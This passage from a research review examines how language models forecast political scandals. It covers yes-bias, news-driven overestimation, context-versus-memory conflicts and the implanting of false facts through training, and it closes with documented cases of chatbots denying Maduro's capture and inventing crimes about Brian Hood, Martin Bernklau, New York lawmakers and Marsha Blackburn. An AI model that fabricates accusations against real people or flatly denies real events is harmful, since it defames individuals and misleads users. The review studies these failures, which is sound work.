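The results also suggest roughly how large the yes-bias is in fairly recent models. A skew of +10, split evenly between both answers, makes each answer 5 points too high. Even the largest average skew comes to about 8 points per answer. If a third of comparable legislators leave, a bias of that size could explain an initial forecast of 40%, but not one of 70%. The scenarios concern exams, small businesses and exercise routines, so the yes-bias for political scandals may be larger or smaller.

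**The role of post-training.** Cho and Koshiyama also compared versions of the same model before and after post-training. Post-training lowered the skew by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family. Some of the Llama figures are uncertain because two of the four models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before post-training.

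Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training determines the direction of the bias. Post-training clearly determined which way the skew moved in these two families, but in four of the nine pairs the skew had the same sign before and after. They suggest, but haven't tested, that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness more and Qwen's rewarded truthfulness more.

The comparison is evidence that post-training can change a model's probabilities substantially without giving it any new facts. It doesn't show that post-training teaches models to expect punishment, since the skew doesn't measure that expectation. The comparison also suggests that findings about one developer's models may not apply to another's. If these leanings carried over to scandals, GPT-5.4 would tend to overestimate both the probability that a senator resigns and the probability that she survives, while Claude Opus 4.6 would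 underestimate both.

Cho and Koshiyama also gave five models evidence that grew stronger in one direction and checked whether their probabilities followed. In English, the probabilities moved in the wrong direction in 28% to 33% of the comparisons. Scandals often unfold like this, as one party leader after another withdraws support. Someone who asks a model for new odds after each withdrawal may see the chance of resignation fall when it should have risen, so a single small change means little.

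### What news does to a forecast

News can push every forecast upward, even though it should help a forecaster. Lu and Zhang mainly tested fabricated articles, but they first ran small models with ordinary news. For each of their 500 questions, software searched a large archive for articles published before the forecast date and gave the model summaries of the most relevant ones.

| | Average forecast | Brier score |
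|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without news | 33% | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with news | 49% | 0.250 |
| Hermes-3-8B without news | 42% | 0.192 |
| Hermes-3-8B with news | 48% | 0.226 |
| Always answering 15% | 15% | 0.127 |

Only 15% of the events happened. Qwen's forecasts were too high by an average of 18 percentage points without news and 34 points with news. With news, its Brier score was the same as that of a forecaster who always answers 50%.

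The news did contain some useful information. If you pick one question that resolved yes and one that resolved no, Qwen's chance of giving the first a higher forecast rose slightly with news, from 71% to 72%. A Brier score is the squared average error plus the variance of the errors, so it is possible to separate the general upward shift from everything else:

without news: 0.159 = 0.18² + 0.127

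with news: 0.250 = 0.34² + 0.134

The news hardly changed how well Qwen distinguished likely events from unlikely ones, but it led Qwen to rate nearly every event as more likely. That upward shift accounts for 0.083 of the 0.091 by which the score worsened.

Qwen's forecasts improved when Lu and Zhang told it to consider base rates and discount speculation, and gave it fewer but more relevant articles. Its average forecast fell to 39% and its Brier score to 0.184, which was still worse than its score without news. Asking for a separate forecast after each article and taking the median helped less, giving a score of 0.222.

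News coverage of a scandal peaks soon after it breaks, whether or not the politician eventually loses office. In the days after prosecutors charge a state legislator with bribery, there may be forty articles that describe the charges, quote opponents who demand a resignation and recall earlier cases, most of which would have appeared even if the legislator later kept the seat.

The correct update depends on how much more common heavy coverage is among legislators who go on to leave than among those who stay. Suppose 90% of those who leave and 80% of those who stay get heavy coverage in the first week. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125, which raises the chance of leaving from 33% to only 36%. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, the average forecast rose from 33% to 49%, which nearly doubled the odds. A model that doubled the odds for the legislator would go from 33% to 50%, 14 points above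 the correct forecast.

This error would be worst when people are most likely to ask for a forecast. After a few months the coverage fades, and if the legislator is still in office, the model may have little recent news to read. It could then lower its estimate of the risk simply because there are fewer articles, even if the danger has not passed. For example, a trial six months away would get little coverage in the meantime.

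News articles might raise the model's forecast only for removal, which dominates the coverage, or they might raise it for any answer of yes. Lu and Zhang didn't ask their questions in both directions, such as "Will she resign?" and "Will she still be in office?" If the articles raise both forecasts, they are strengthening a bias toward answering yes. If they raise only the forecast for resignation, the model is responding to what the articles are about.

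**Rumors, recent events and changed meanings.** Karkar and Chopra gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets, first without news and then with up to ten news excerpts. They describe three ways in which the excerpts turned correct answers into wrong ones:

- *Rumors:* A model correctly doubted that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. It changed its mind after reading that such an increase was likely.
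- *Recent events:* A model correctly predicted that a stock index would not close above a certain level, then reversed its answer after reading about record highs in the previous few days.
- *Changed meanings:* A question asked when applications for MATS would open. Without news, a model took this to be an academic program. With news, it decided that the question was about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

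All three errors could easily occur in forecasts about a scandal. Reports that party leaders are "expected" to demand a resignation resemble the tariff headlines, since the leaders may never make the demand, and the politician may ignore it if they do. A model can also give three days of bad news more weight than a politician's long record of surviving similar stories. Finally, it can mistake one meaning of a phrase for another. Politicians "step down" from committees, "step aside" during investigations and "suspend" campaigns, and only some of these count as leaving office or a race. A model that reads that a senator has stepped down as a committee chair could wrongly conclude that she has given up her seat.

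These are individual examples, and Karkar and Chopra don't count how often each error occurred. Giving the models news made little difference on the 25 political questions, and the changes were small enough that they could be due to chance. With news, GPT-5 got two more questions right and DeepSeek-R1 got one more, while Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.1 each got one fewer right.

The Brier scores are hard to use. Without news, GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If a model answers yes only when its probability of yes is at least 50%, and no only when it is at most 50%, the squared error is at most 0.25 for each correct answer and at most 1 for each wrong one. The Brier score is the average of these errors, so it can't exceed 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The scoring may have treated high confidence in "no" as a high probability of "yes."

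**News with a consistent slant.** Larger models can also follow the emphasis of their sources. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini on 111 prediction markets about Ukraine. The models predicted where each market's probability would move over the next week, first using only the market's description and recent prices, and then also using English-language news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments.

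On questions about whether one side would capture a town, the extra material raised forecasts by 0.5 to 2.4 points on average. When it raised a forecast, the change was in the wrong direction 64% to 72% of the time. Only 3 of the 65 territorial questions resolved yes. The models' written reasoning contained 60 discussions of what would happen "if Russia succeeds" and none of what would happen "if Ukraine succeeds." Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias. On diplomatic questions, the extra material did no such harm.

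The average shifts are much smaller than those in Lu and Zhang's experiment. The models may be better, but they also had the current market probability as a reliable starting point. The news came together with the map and the comments, which may have caused part of the shift.

Scandal coverage may have a similar imbalance. Reporters can describe a call for resignation, but they have no event to describe when forty colleagues say nothing, even though that silence may mean the politician is safe. Sources closer to the decision, such as local party officials or reporters who cover the legislature, might correct some of this, as the Ukrainian sources did, but none of these studies tested that for scandals.

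One of Khandoga and colleagues' examples reflects social expectations more than the slant of the news. All three models confidently and wrongly predicted that President Zelensky would wear a suit to the pope's funeral. They seem to have based this on how a head of state ought to dress at a funeral, even though Zelensky had worn military-style clothing in public for most of the war. A model would make the same mistake if it predicted that a disgraced minister would resign just because resigning is the decent thing to do.

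### A theory in the prompt

People who ask about scandals often include a theory in the question, such as that corruption always catches up with politicians or that scandals no longer matter. *Does the story you hand an AI decide its answer?* describes an experiment on how such theories affect forecasts. Two models received four theories of history and estimated the chance that each of 20 invented nations would collapse, for a total of 600 forecasts.

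One of the theories raised the models' estimates of the risk of collapse across the whole set of nations. Seven forecasts changed to collapse, and none changed the other way. But the ranking of nations by risk hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98.

Because the nations are invented, no one can say which estimates were too high. The experiment suggests that, for real politicians, a model may consistently rank who is in most danger even though the wording of the prompt shifts all the probabilities. The user who believes that corruption always catches up with politicians might get 60% for the legislator and 40% for a colleague with a minor expenses problem, while the other user might get 35% and 15%. Both would learn that the legislator is in more danger, but each could also think the numbers confirm their own theory.

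In *OptimismBench*, forecasts differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 points for Claude Sonnet depending on whether one favorable or one unfavorable sentence was added to a scenario. Some of that difference is reasonable, since a founder with ten years of experience is more likely to succeed than a beginner. A theory of history contains no such facts about the nation being forecast, so it gives much less reason to change a forecast.

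### Which errors current models still make

Few of these results come from the strongest models available in December 2026. The error least likely to persist to the same degree is the sharp rise in forecasts when models are given news. Lu and Zhang found it in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Wang and colleagues found that news improved forecasts overall in newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, which probably would not have happened if news had raised their forecasts as sharply as it raised Qwen's.

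Models have continued to trust the wrong report for longer, and some of the failures that Wang and colleagues traced resemble the tariff example. These cases are a minority, but a model that does well on most political questions could still make this error often when asked about scandals, because scandals attract many anonymous reports.

Cho and Koshiyama found in 2026 that GPT-5.4 and most of the other models they tested still had a yes-bias. The direction of the bias differed between developers and even between models from the same developer, so one can't tell from these results whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 leans toward yes or no. Anyone can check by asking the model inverted pairs of questions about many politicians.

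How close a model's forecast stays to 50% probably depends more on the question than on the model. Detailed reporting about a senator is good reason to move away from 50%, while two short articles about a state legislator may not be. If politicians leave office after a scandal less often than they survive it, as in the House, forecasts that stay near 50% for lack of information would look like predictions of punishment, and the apparent effect would be largest for the least-known politicians.

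Instructions alone may not correct these errors. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024. Asking first for the historical frequency of similar events improved the average Brier score by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. Asking the models to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.030. Newer models reason much better, so the second result may no longer hold.

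Giving a model the base rate could work better than asking it to estimate one. When Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios stated a probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated it correctly, but this was easy because the scenarios gave no reason to change the number. If a user tells a model that a third of comparable legislators leave office, its forecast should start near 33%, but the model must still estimate how far to adjust that figure in response to forty articles about bribery.

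## When the news contradicts what the model remembers

The forty articles about the legislator's bribery charges add to what a model learned in training, but other articles contradict it. If the training text covered a politician's indictment at length, and a new article reports that a judge has dismissed the charges, the model has two accounts to draw on and only the new one is current. A model with a punishment prior might give the new report too little weight, because the accused politician has gone unpunished. But models also give too little weight to true reports that have nothing to do with punishment, so this error alone is weak evidence of such a prior.

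### Three kinds of conflict

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, takes three kinds of knowledge conflict from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues:

- **Context-memory conflict:** a document in the context contradicts parametric memory. The model learned that a state treasurer is awaiting trial, and the user pastes in an article about the dismissal.
- **Inter-context conflict:** two documents contradict each other. One article reports that the treasurer will resign on Friday, and another quotes her denial.
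- **Intra-memory conflict:** the training text itself contained both versions. The model's answer may then depend on how the user words the question.

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) describe how to create a context-memory conflict. They first ask a model a question, such as what a country's capital is, without giving it any document, and record the answer. Then they write a statement that contradicts this answer and put it in front of the same question. They classify the new reply as *parametric* if it repeats the first answer, *conflicting* if it follows the statement, and *other* if it does neither.

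These labels show where an answer came from, not whether it is correct. In most such experiments the document is false, so a model that relies on its memory usually gives the better answer. When the document is news from after the knowledge cutoff, a model that follows the document usually does better. A model that scores well for resisting false documents could therefore wrongly reject a true report of yesterday's acquittal.

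Bae and colleagues tested three small Llama 3 models. On capitals, the models answered mostly from memory, but on Olympic gold medalists they mostly followed the statement, probably because they remembered fewer of the winners. The larger models relied on memory more. In programming tasks, all three models usually kept using a function after reading that it was obsolete, but there the larger models followed the statement more often.

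### Why the studies disagree

Two older studies seem to contradict each other. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced the correct name with a wrong one. According to Jeripity Venkata, their seven models answered from memory instead of the passage about 47% of the time, so they accepted the wrong name at most about 53% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models accepted these about 96% of the time.

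Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how coherent the passages were. If someone replaces Angela Merkel's name with Emmanuel Macron's in an article about her childhood in East Germany, the rest of the article still describes Merkel, and a model can detect the mismatch. A passage written from scratch about Macron's East German childhood would be just as false but would contain no such clues.

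This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used models from different years, and Jeripity Venkata didn't vary coherence in his own experiments. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) came closer to testing it directly in *Memory vs. Context?*, where they replaced a one-sentence false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (word fragments) that elaborated on it. All 31 of the openly available models they tested then followed the context more often, by 1 to 57 percentage points (median 19).

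The passage was also longer than the sentence, so length could have caused the increase. To check, Fouilhé and colleagues kept the short false statement and inserted an unrelated paragraph about plant cells before the question. With the added paragraph, one older model, Pythia-2.8B, followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%. But in many newer models, the same paragraph lowered the rate, by as much as 39 points. Only the coherent passage raised the rate in every model.

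Jeripity Venkata argues that other disagreements arise because researchers have compared three different situations, which he calls regimes. In the first, the model sees a single document and a question, and its reply depends mainly on the quality of the document. In the second, the model's remembered answer can also affect the reply, for example because the model has just given that answer, and the reply depends mainly on how well the model knows the fact. In the third, the user's instructions determine which source the model should use.

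He tested this with 450 trivia questions, mostly about films and books. He recorded each model's unaided answer, then put a false sentence before the question, such as one naming the wrong director for *The Dark Knight*. To create the second regime, he showed the model a conversation in which it had already answered, followed by a message saying that a new source disagreed. For the third, he used 100 of the questions and told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence. "Obscure" questions are the third whose subjects had the fewest views on Wikipedia, and "famous" questions are the third whose subjects had the most.

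| Model | Sentence alone | After answering, obscure subject | After answering, famous subject | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When told to answer only from the document, every model followed the false sentence every time. Instructions made a bigger difference than anything else for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Gemini rarely kept an answer it had already given, but it ignored the false sentence almost nine times in ten when told to.

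The models' own answers had to appear as a separate turn in the conversation. When Jeripity Venkata instead put "You said" and the answer in the same message as the false sentence, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time, about as often as when it saw that sentence alone. A researcher who used only that wording would have concluded that GPT-5.5 doesn't defend its answers.

Many of the answers the models changed were wrong to begin with. Unaided, the models got only 40% to 62% of the questions right. In the "You said" condition, Llama followed the false sentence 83% of the time when its first answer was wrong and 57% when it was right. So some of the models' apparent openness to new information comes from not knowing the answer.

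If the pattern holds for political news, a model will nearly always base its answer on an article that the user pastes in along with the question. If the user first asks whether a senator is still in office, is told that he resigned, and only then pastes in an article that contradicts this, the model may be more likely to stick to its first answer. This should happen more with a famous senator than with a state legislator whom the model barely remembers. However, these predictions are based on results for trivia questions, and a full article from a known newspaper may be more persuasive than one unsourced sentence.

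Fouilhé and colleagues also show that a single measurement can mislead. Across their 31 models, larger ones tended to rely more on memory (a rank correlation of 0.53). Seventeen of the models were more resistant to false statements about frequently mentioned countries than to those about rarely mentioned ones, in line with Jeripity Venkata's finding on famous subjects. But in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, how often a country was mentioned made no difference.

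The wording of the question had a larger effect than either. After the same kind of false statement, Qwen3-14B never answered from memory when the prompt ended with a plain question about the country's capital. When the prompt ended with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of [country] is", the model answered from memory 95% of the time. Someone who tested the model with only one of these prompts could conclude that it always accepts new information or that it almost never does, depending on which prompt they used.

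Repetition also mattered. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice instead of once, Pythia models of every size followed it 85% to 97% of the time. Post-training changed reliance on memory in different directions across model families, raising it by 21 points on average in the Ministral-3 Instruct models and lowering it by 13 in the Qwen3 models.

All these models completed raw text and had only ten tokens to answer, so the exact figures don't apply to a chatbot, though the sensitivity to wording may well carry over to some extent. A user who asks "He had to resign in the end, of course?" might get an answer from the model's memory, where a neutral question would get one from the article.

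### Facts that change over time

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote lecture by Augenstein (2025), distinguishes three types of facts. *Static* facts, such as who directed a film, have only one version. *Temporal* facts, such as whether the treasurer is in office, can change, for instance at an election. *Disputable* facts depend on one's point of view. Whether the treasurer abused her position may remain disputable even after a judge dismisses the charges.

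Augenstein's group found that altered documents changed models' answers about static facts more than their answers about facts that often change. This is surprising because models learned several versions of the changing facts and might be expected to give them up easily. A fact's changeability was a better predictor of resistance than its subject's popularity, but the relationship was weak. Jeripity Venkata gives the correlation as −0.27, which means changeability accounts for about 7% of the variation.

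His own data show no such effect. He counted how often editors had revised each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the count didn't help predict which answers the models would keep. But most of his questions were about films and books, where a revision rarely means the fact has changed. Political offices are closer to Augenstein's temporal facts, so her finding is probably the better guide to them.

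Augenstein also warns that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject documents. Her group collected real documents that people might retrieve to check a claim. These seldom contradicted what the models had learned, and models rejected them less often than artificial ones. Models made more use of documents that were assertive and to the point, and of those published after the claim. A report that begins "A judge dismissed all charges on Tuesday" has both advantages, since it is direct and newer than the accusation.

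**Old and new versions in memory.** Sometimes a model gives an outdated answer even though it has learned the newer one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four small open models on 8,746 changes between 2010 and 2024 in who held a position such as head of government, company chair or sports coach. The models favored the previous holder over the new one in 53% to 54% of cases.

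Often, the models probably hadn't learned the new holder's name well enough to produce it. Hossain and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where a model could produce the newer name if the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of these, the model still gave the old name when the question had no date. This happened most often with heads of state. Starting the prompt with a date recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of the affected cases.

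The same thing could happen with the treasurer if the model's training text included 500 articles about her indictment and 20 about the dismissal of the charges. If a user then asked about her legal situation, the model might describe a pending trial, even though it could have described the dismissal if the user had written "As of December 2026".

This kind of error is easy to mistake for a punishment prior because accusations come before exoneration. An outdated account of a politician who survived a scandal will therefore usually be harsher than the current one. For a politician who fell, the outdated account is too lenient because it describes the person as still in office. A researcher who collected only cases of survival would find models' outdated answers consistently too harsh, even if the models did not expect punishment at all.

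### What makes a true report hard to accept

A model might fail to update on a true report because it memorized the old fact well, because the report is implausible, or because the report doesn't fit a familiar story. The trivia experiments support the first explanation, at least for models that have already committed to an answer. The other two are harder to separate from each other, since a report that doesn't fit the usual story may seem implausible for that reason.

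Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied plausibility by implanting false facts. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them together with ordinary web text. This changes the model's parametric memory, whereas an article in a prompt changes only its context. Their 24 facts fell into four groups:

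| Group | Example of an implanted falsehood |
|---|---|
| Events after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obvious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

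Slocum and colleagues then tested how deeply the model had learned each fact. They checked whether it used the fact in related tasks and kept to it when challenged. They also compared the model's internal representation of the fact with those of true statements.

Most of the implanted facts persisted when challenged. The model usually kept asserting them through a four-turn debate with another model, and even after the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false. The exceptions were mostly the obvious falsehoods. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but labeled the law false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

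In a separate test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements using the model's internal activity. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods, but only two of the five invented events dated before the cutoff and none of those dated after it.

A dismissed indictment is much more like the golfer's decision than the law of gravity. Judges dismiss charges and voters re-elect accused politicians, and neither event contradicts basic knowledge of the world, so that kind of implausibility shouldn't prevent a model from absorbing such a report. If models still absorbed reports of exoneration less readily than equally plausible reports of conviction, the cause would have to be something else, plausibly a poor fit with a familiar story. No published study seems to have made that comparison, and Slocum and colleagues didn't rate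 how well their facts fit any kind of story.

Slocum and colleagues also tried stating the false facts in a prompt instead of training the model on them. The model used these facts in related tasks about as readily as when it was trained on them, but often abandoned them when challenged. News articles also reach a model through its context, so a model that bases its answer on an article may change that answer when a user questions it.

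Sutradhar and Roger (2026) examined such answers more closely in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* by putting false facts in the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with a false fact, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it presented the fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. The researchers also translated the model's internal activity into words partway through its processing. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it didn't.

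Those facts were false, so this doesn't show that models treat true news as false without saying so. Naming the source is also good practice, because a reply that begins "According to the article, a judge dismissed the charges" lets readers evaluate the source. It's a problem only if the rest of the answer doesn't take the dismissal into account.

What a user asks a model to do can also affect whether it doubts a report. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked four models to judge whether individual news passages were fabricated. The models misclassified 46% of the genuine passages as fabricated, with rates ranging from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. All events after a model's cutoff are unfamiliar to it, so real and invented news can look alike. Yet when asked to forecast, the models usually followed even invented articles, and their written reasoning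 seldom included doubts about whether the events had happened.

A model may therefore say, without justification, that a report about the treasurer isn't real when a user asks whether it is, yet rely on the same article completely when a user pastes it in and asks about her chances. Researchers testing whether models resist stories of exoneration need to ask both kinds of question.

### The capture of Maduro

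On January 3, 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country (Fortune, 2026). Hours later, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and said that the United States had not invaded Venezuela or captured Maduro. Perplexity, an AI search engine, also denied the event and suggested that Barrett had come across misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make this mistake, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (*Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*).

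The knowledge cutoff is enough to explain what ChatGPT wrote. The version Barrett used had a cutoff of September 2024, when Maduro was president. Unless the model searches, the only report of the capture in its context is the user's question. Foreign troops very rarely seize a sitting president, so a careful forecaster with no news since September 2024 would also have doubted the claim. The model's mistake was to deny the event outright when it had no information about the period after its cutoff.

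A narrative prior adds nothing to this explanation. US prosecutors had charged Maduro with drug trafficking offenses in 2020, so his capture fits the story of a wrongdoer who finally gets caught, and a model with a punishment prior should have found the news easier to accept. But the denial isn't good evidence against a punishment prior, because a memory more than a year out of date could easily have outweighed the prior.

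CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, argues against blaming the cutoff. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concludes that the fault was an inconsistent decision about when to search. A Perplexity spokesperson gave a similar explanation, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used fewer resources to answer it.

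The cutoff explains why the model gave that answer without searching, and the faulty decision explains why it didn't search. The model apparently had no document about the capture, so the failure did not involve a conflict between memory and a document.

Republic World (2026) reported what may be a real example of such a conflict. In the news site's test, ChatGPT cited news articles about Maduro's capture but treated them as speculative and rejected the premise of the question. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. The report, last updated on January 5, describes a single test, so it shows only that such an answer can occur.

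Models make the same kind of mistake when no scandal is involved. Public broadcasters in 18 countries tested four AI assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him, according to RNZ (2025). If the outdated answers had been about a minister who survived a scandal, someone might have suspected a bias toward predicting punishment.

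### An indictment, a dismissal and a re-election

In an invented example, prosecutors indict a state treasurer in March 2026 for steering contracts to a donor. A model's training text ends in June. In September a judge dismisses the charges, and in November voters re-elect her. In December a user pastes in an article that reports both events and asks the model about the treasurer's future.

The model may *refuse the article*, replying that the treasurer is awaiting trial and that the article may be mistaken. It may *accept the article*, report that her case was dismissed and she was re-elected, and use both facts in everything it writes afterward. Or it may *accept the article but reason as if she had lost office*, summarizing the news correctly and then drafting an invitation to "the former treasurer" or discussing who will replace her.

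| | Is she awaiting trial? | Who will present the state's accounts in March? | Chance that she leaves office within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the article | Yes | Possibly a successor | 45% |
| Accepts it | No | She will | 6% |
| Accepts it but reasons as if she had fallen | No | An acting treasurer | 40% |

Suppose the correct forecast is 6% and the model gave 45% before it saw the article. The article should then have reduced the model's odds by a factor of about 13. The model in the last row reduced its odds by a factor of only 1.2, although its answer about the trial is correct. A researcher who asked only whether the politician was awaiting trial would conclude that this model had taken the news into account.

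The tests that Slocum and colleagues used for implanted facts could catch this failure. The researchers requested work that depended on a fact without mentioning it, such as code for a smart oven from a model trained to treat 450°F as the correct temperature for baking cakes. In the treasurer's case, a user could ask for a seating plan for next month's budget hearing or a list of the state's elected officials. A model that has fully incorporated the article would include her in both.

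A forecast can be right to give the indictment some weight even after its dismissal, because prosecutors may appeal and an ethics committee may still investigate. If a colleague who was never charged has a 4% chance of leaving within a year, 6% is reasonable for the treasurer.

The forecast of 40% could have several causes besides a punishment prior. The model may be following the article only superficially, as models in the prompting experiments did. It may also be discounting the article as possibly fake without indicating this, or it may have a bias toward answering yes. Researchers would need to compare such cases with ones where the article reports punishment but the model remembers that the politician survived to isolate a punishment prior.

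Search results can make the problem worse. A model that looks up the treasurer might find ten articles about the indictment and one about the dismissal. All were accurate when published, but only the one about the dismissal is current. Jeripity Venkata cites two earlier studies in which models that read conflicting passages favored the one that agreed with their memory. Here, the model's memory and the ten older articles all describe a politician facing trial. If repetition has an effect similar to the one Fouilhé and colleagues found, the model could follow the older articles simply because there are more of them.

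Some software can detect when a document contradicts a model's memory and warn the model. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a detector that reached an F1 score of 84.3 out of 100 on their own test sentences. Conflicts within memory are harder to find. Hossain and colleagues tried to detect them automatically, with results ranging from slightly worse than guessing to modestly better. A detector would also need to treat an indictment in March and a dismissal in September as both true, and use the later event to determine the politician's current situation.

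Users can do part of this themselves by stating today's date, asking for the latest development and telling the model to rely on the article. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, all five models followed the document every time when told to use only that document. But all the documents were false, so the same instruction would lead a model to accept a hoax about the treasurer's acquittal as readily as a true report.

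## Invented stories of guilt and punishment

Besides repeating outdated facts, models have described crimes, convictions and resignations that never happened. These stories are not clear evidence of a punishment prior, which concerns what happens to people who are guilty. The people in the best-known stories had done nothing wrong, so the models' first mistake was about their guilt.

### Confabulation and three other errors

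*Confabulation* is a fluent, specific and false account that a model produces where it lacks the facts. Someone who asks about the indicted state treasurer in December, after the dismissal and her re-election, could get any of four wrong answers:

- **Outdated answer:** "She is awaiting trial." This was true until September.
- **Wrong forecast:** "She will probably resign by spring." She may not, but the answer makes no claim about the past.
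- **Misread source:** "She pleaded guilty." The article in the model's context says that the donor did.
- **Confabulation:** "She pleaded guilty in October and is serving 30 months." This never happened, and no document says it did.

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) classifies false answers by type and also gives outdated ones their own category. Misread sources are harder to tell apart from confabulations, because users rarely see everything a chatbot retrieved and one answer can contain both. Newswav's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* describes a case with both kinds of error. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two Munich publishers to fraud. The summaries confused the publishers with other, genuinely questionable companies and made connections that appeared in none of the attached sources. Google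 could still appeal the ruling.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define confabulation more narrowly in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, as a confident error that persists however a user phrases the question. If any rewording with the same meaning gets the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*, because the model could have produced the fact. If no wording gets the right answer but at least one gets an expression of uncertainty, they don't count the error as a hallucination. They found that about ten rewordings were enough to classify most errors. Hardly anyone in the cases below seems to have tried that many, so only the broader definition can cover them all.

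### What the models invented

Brian Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and his lawyers say that prosecutors never charged him, according to ThePrint's *Australian mayor readies world's 1st defamation case against OpenAI over ChatGPT content*. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, and members of the public told him that ChatGPT listed him among the guilty. He told The Courier that the chatbot had described a conviction and 30 months in jail, both invented, alongside paragraphs in which the names, dates and places were correct.

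**Martin Bernklau**, a German journalist, spent decades covering trials in Tübingen. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it would describe his articles. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that Copilot falsely described him as a child abuser who had confessed and felt remorse, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a man who cheated widows. All of these were defendants in cases he had reported on. The confession may have been a defendant's, or Copilot may have invented it. The whole answer may even have come from misreading his articles, since Copilot searches the web and could have had them in its context.

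Prosecutors rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint because no real person had written the text. Copilot's claims about him disappeared after a data protection official contacted Microsoft, but returned a few days later. By September 2024, Microsoft had given Copilot a fixed reply stating that he was innocent, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported in May that Bernklau's attempt to take legal action had initially failed.

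**New York lawmakers.** In 2024 the local politics magazine City & State entered the names of more than a dozen state lawmakers into Meta AI, each followed by "sexual harassment". For most of them, the chatbot invented allegations, investigations and penalties (*Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment*). The most common invented penalty was losing committee posts. In one invented story, a lawmaker resigned in a year when that person wasn't in office.

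When asked a direct question, such as whether a lawmaker had ever faced such an accusation, Meta AI often replied correctly that it could find no information. Under Kim and colleagues' definitions, that reply could make the original error a semantic illusion, or it could count as an admission of uncertainty. Either way, the error would not be a confabulation in their sense. But the original prompt, a name followed by two words, isn't clearly the same question, so their test may not apply.

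**Marsha Blackburn.** In October 2025 Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to Google about Gemma, one of its freely downloadable models. Someone had asked it, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Gemma replied that a state trooper had made an allegation against her during her 1987 campaign for the state senate. Blackburn (2025) states that there was no such accusation or trooper, that the campaign took place in 1998, and that Gemma's links led to error pages or unrelated articles. Gemma invented the offence and Blackburn's role in it, but the answer she quotes includes no punishment.

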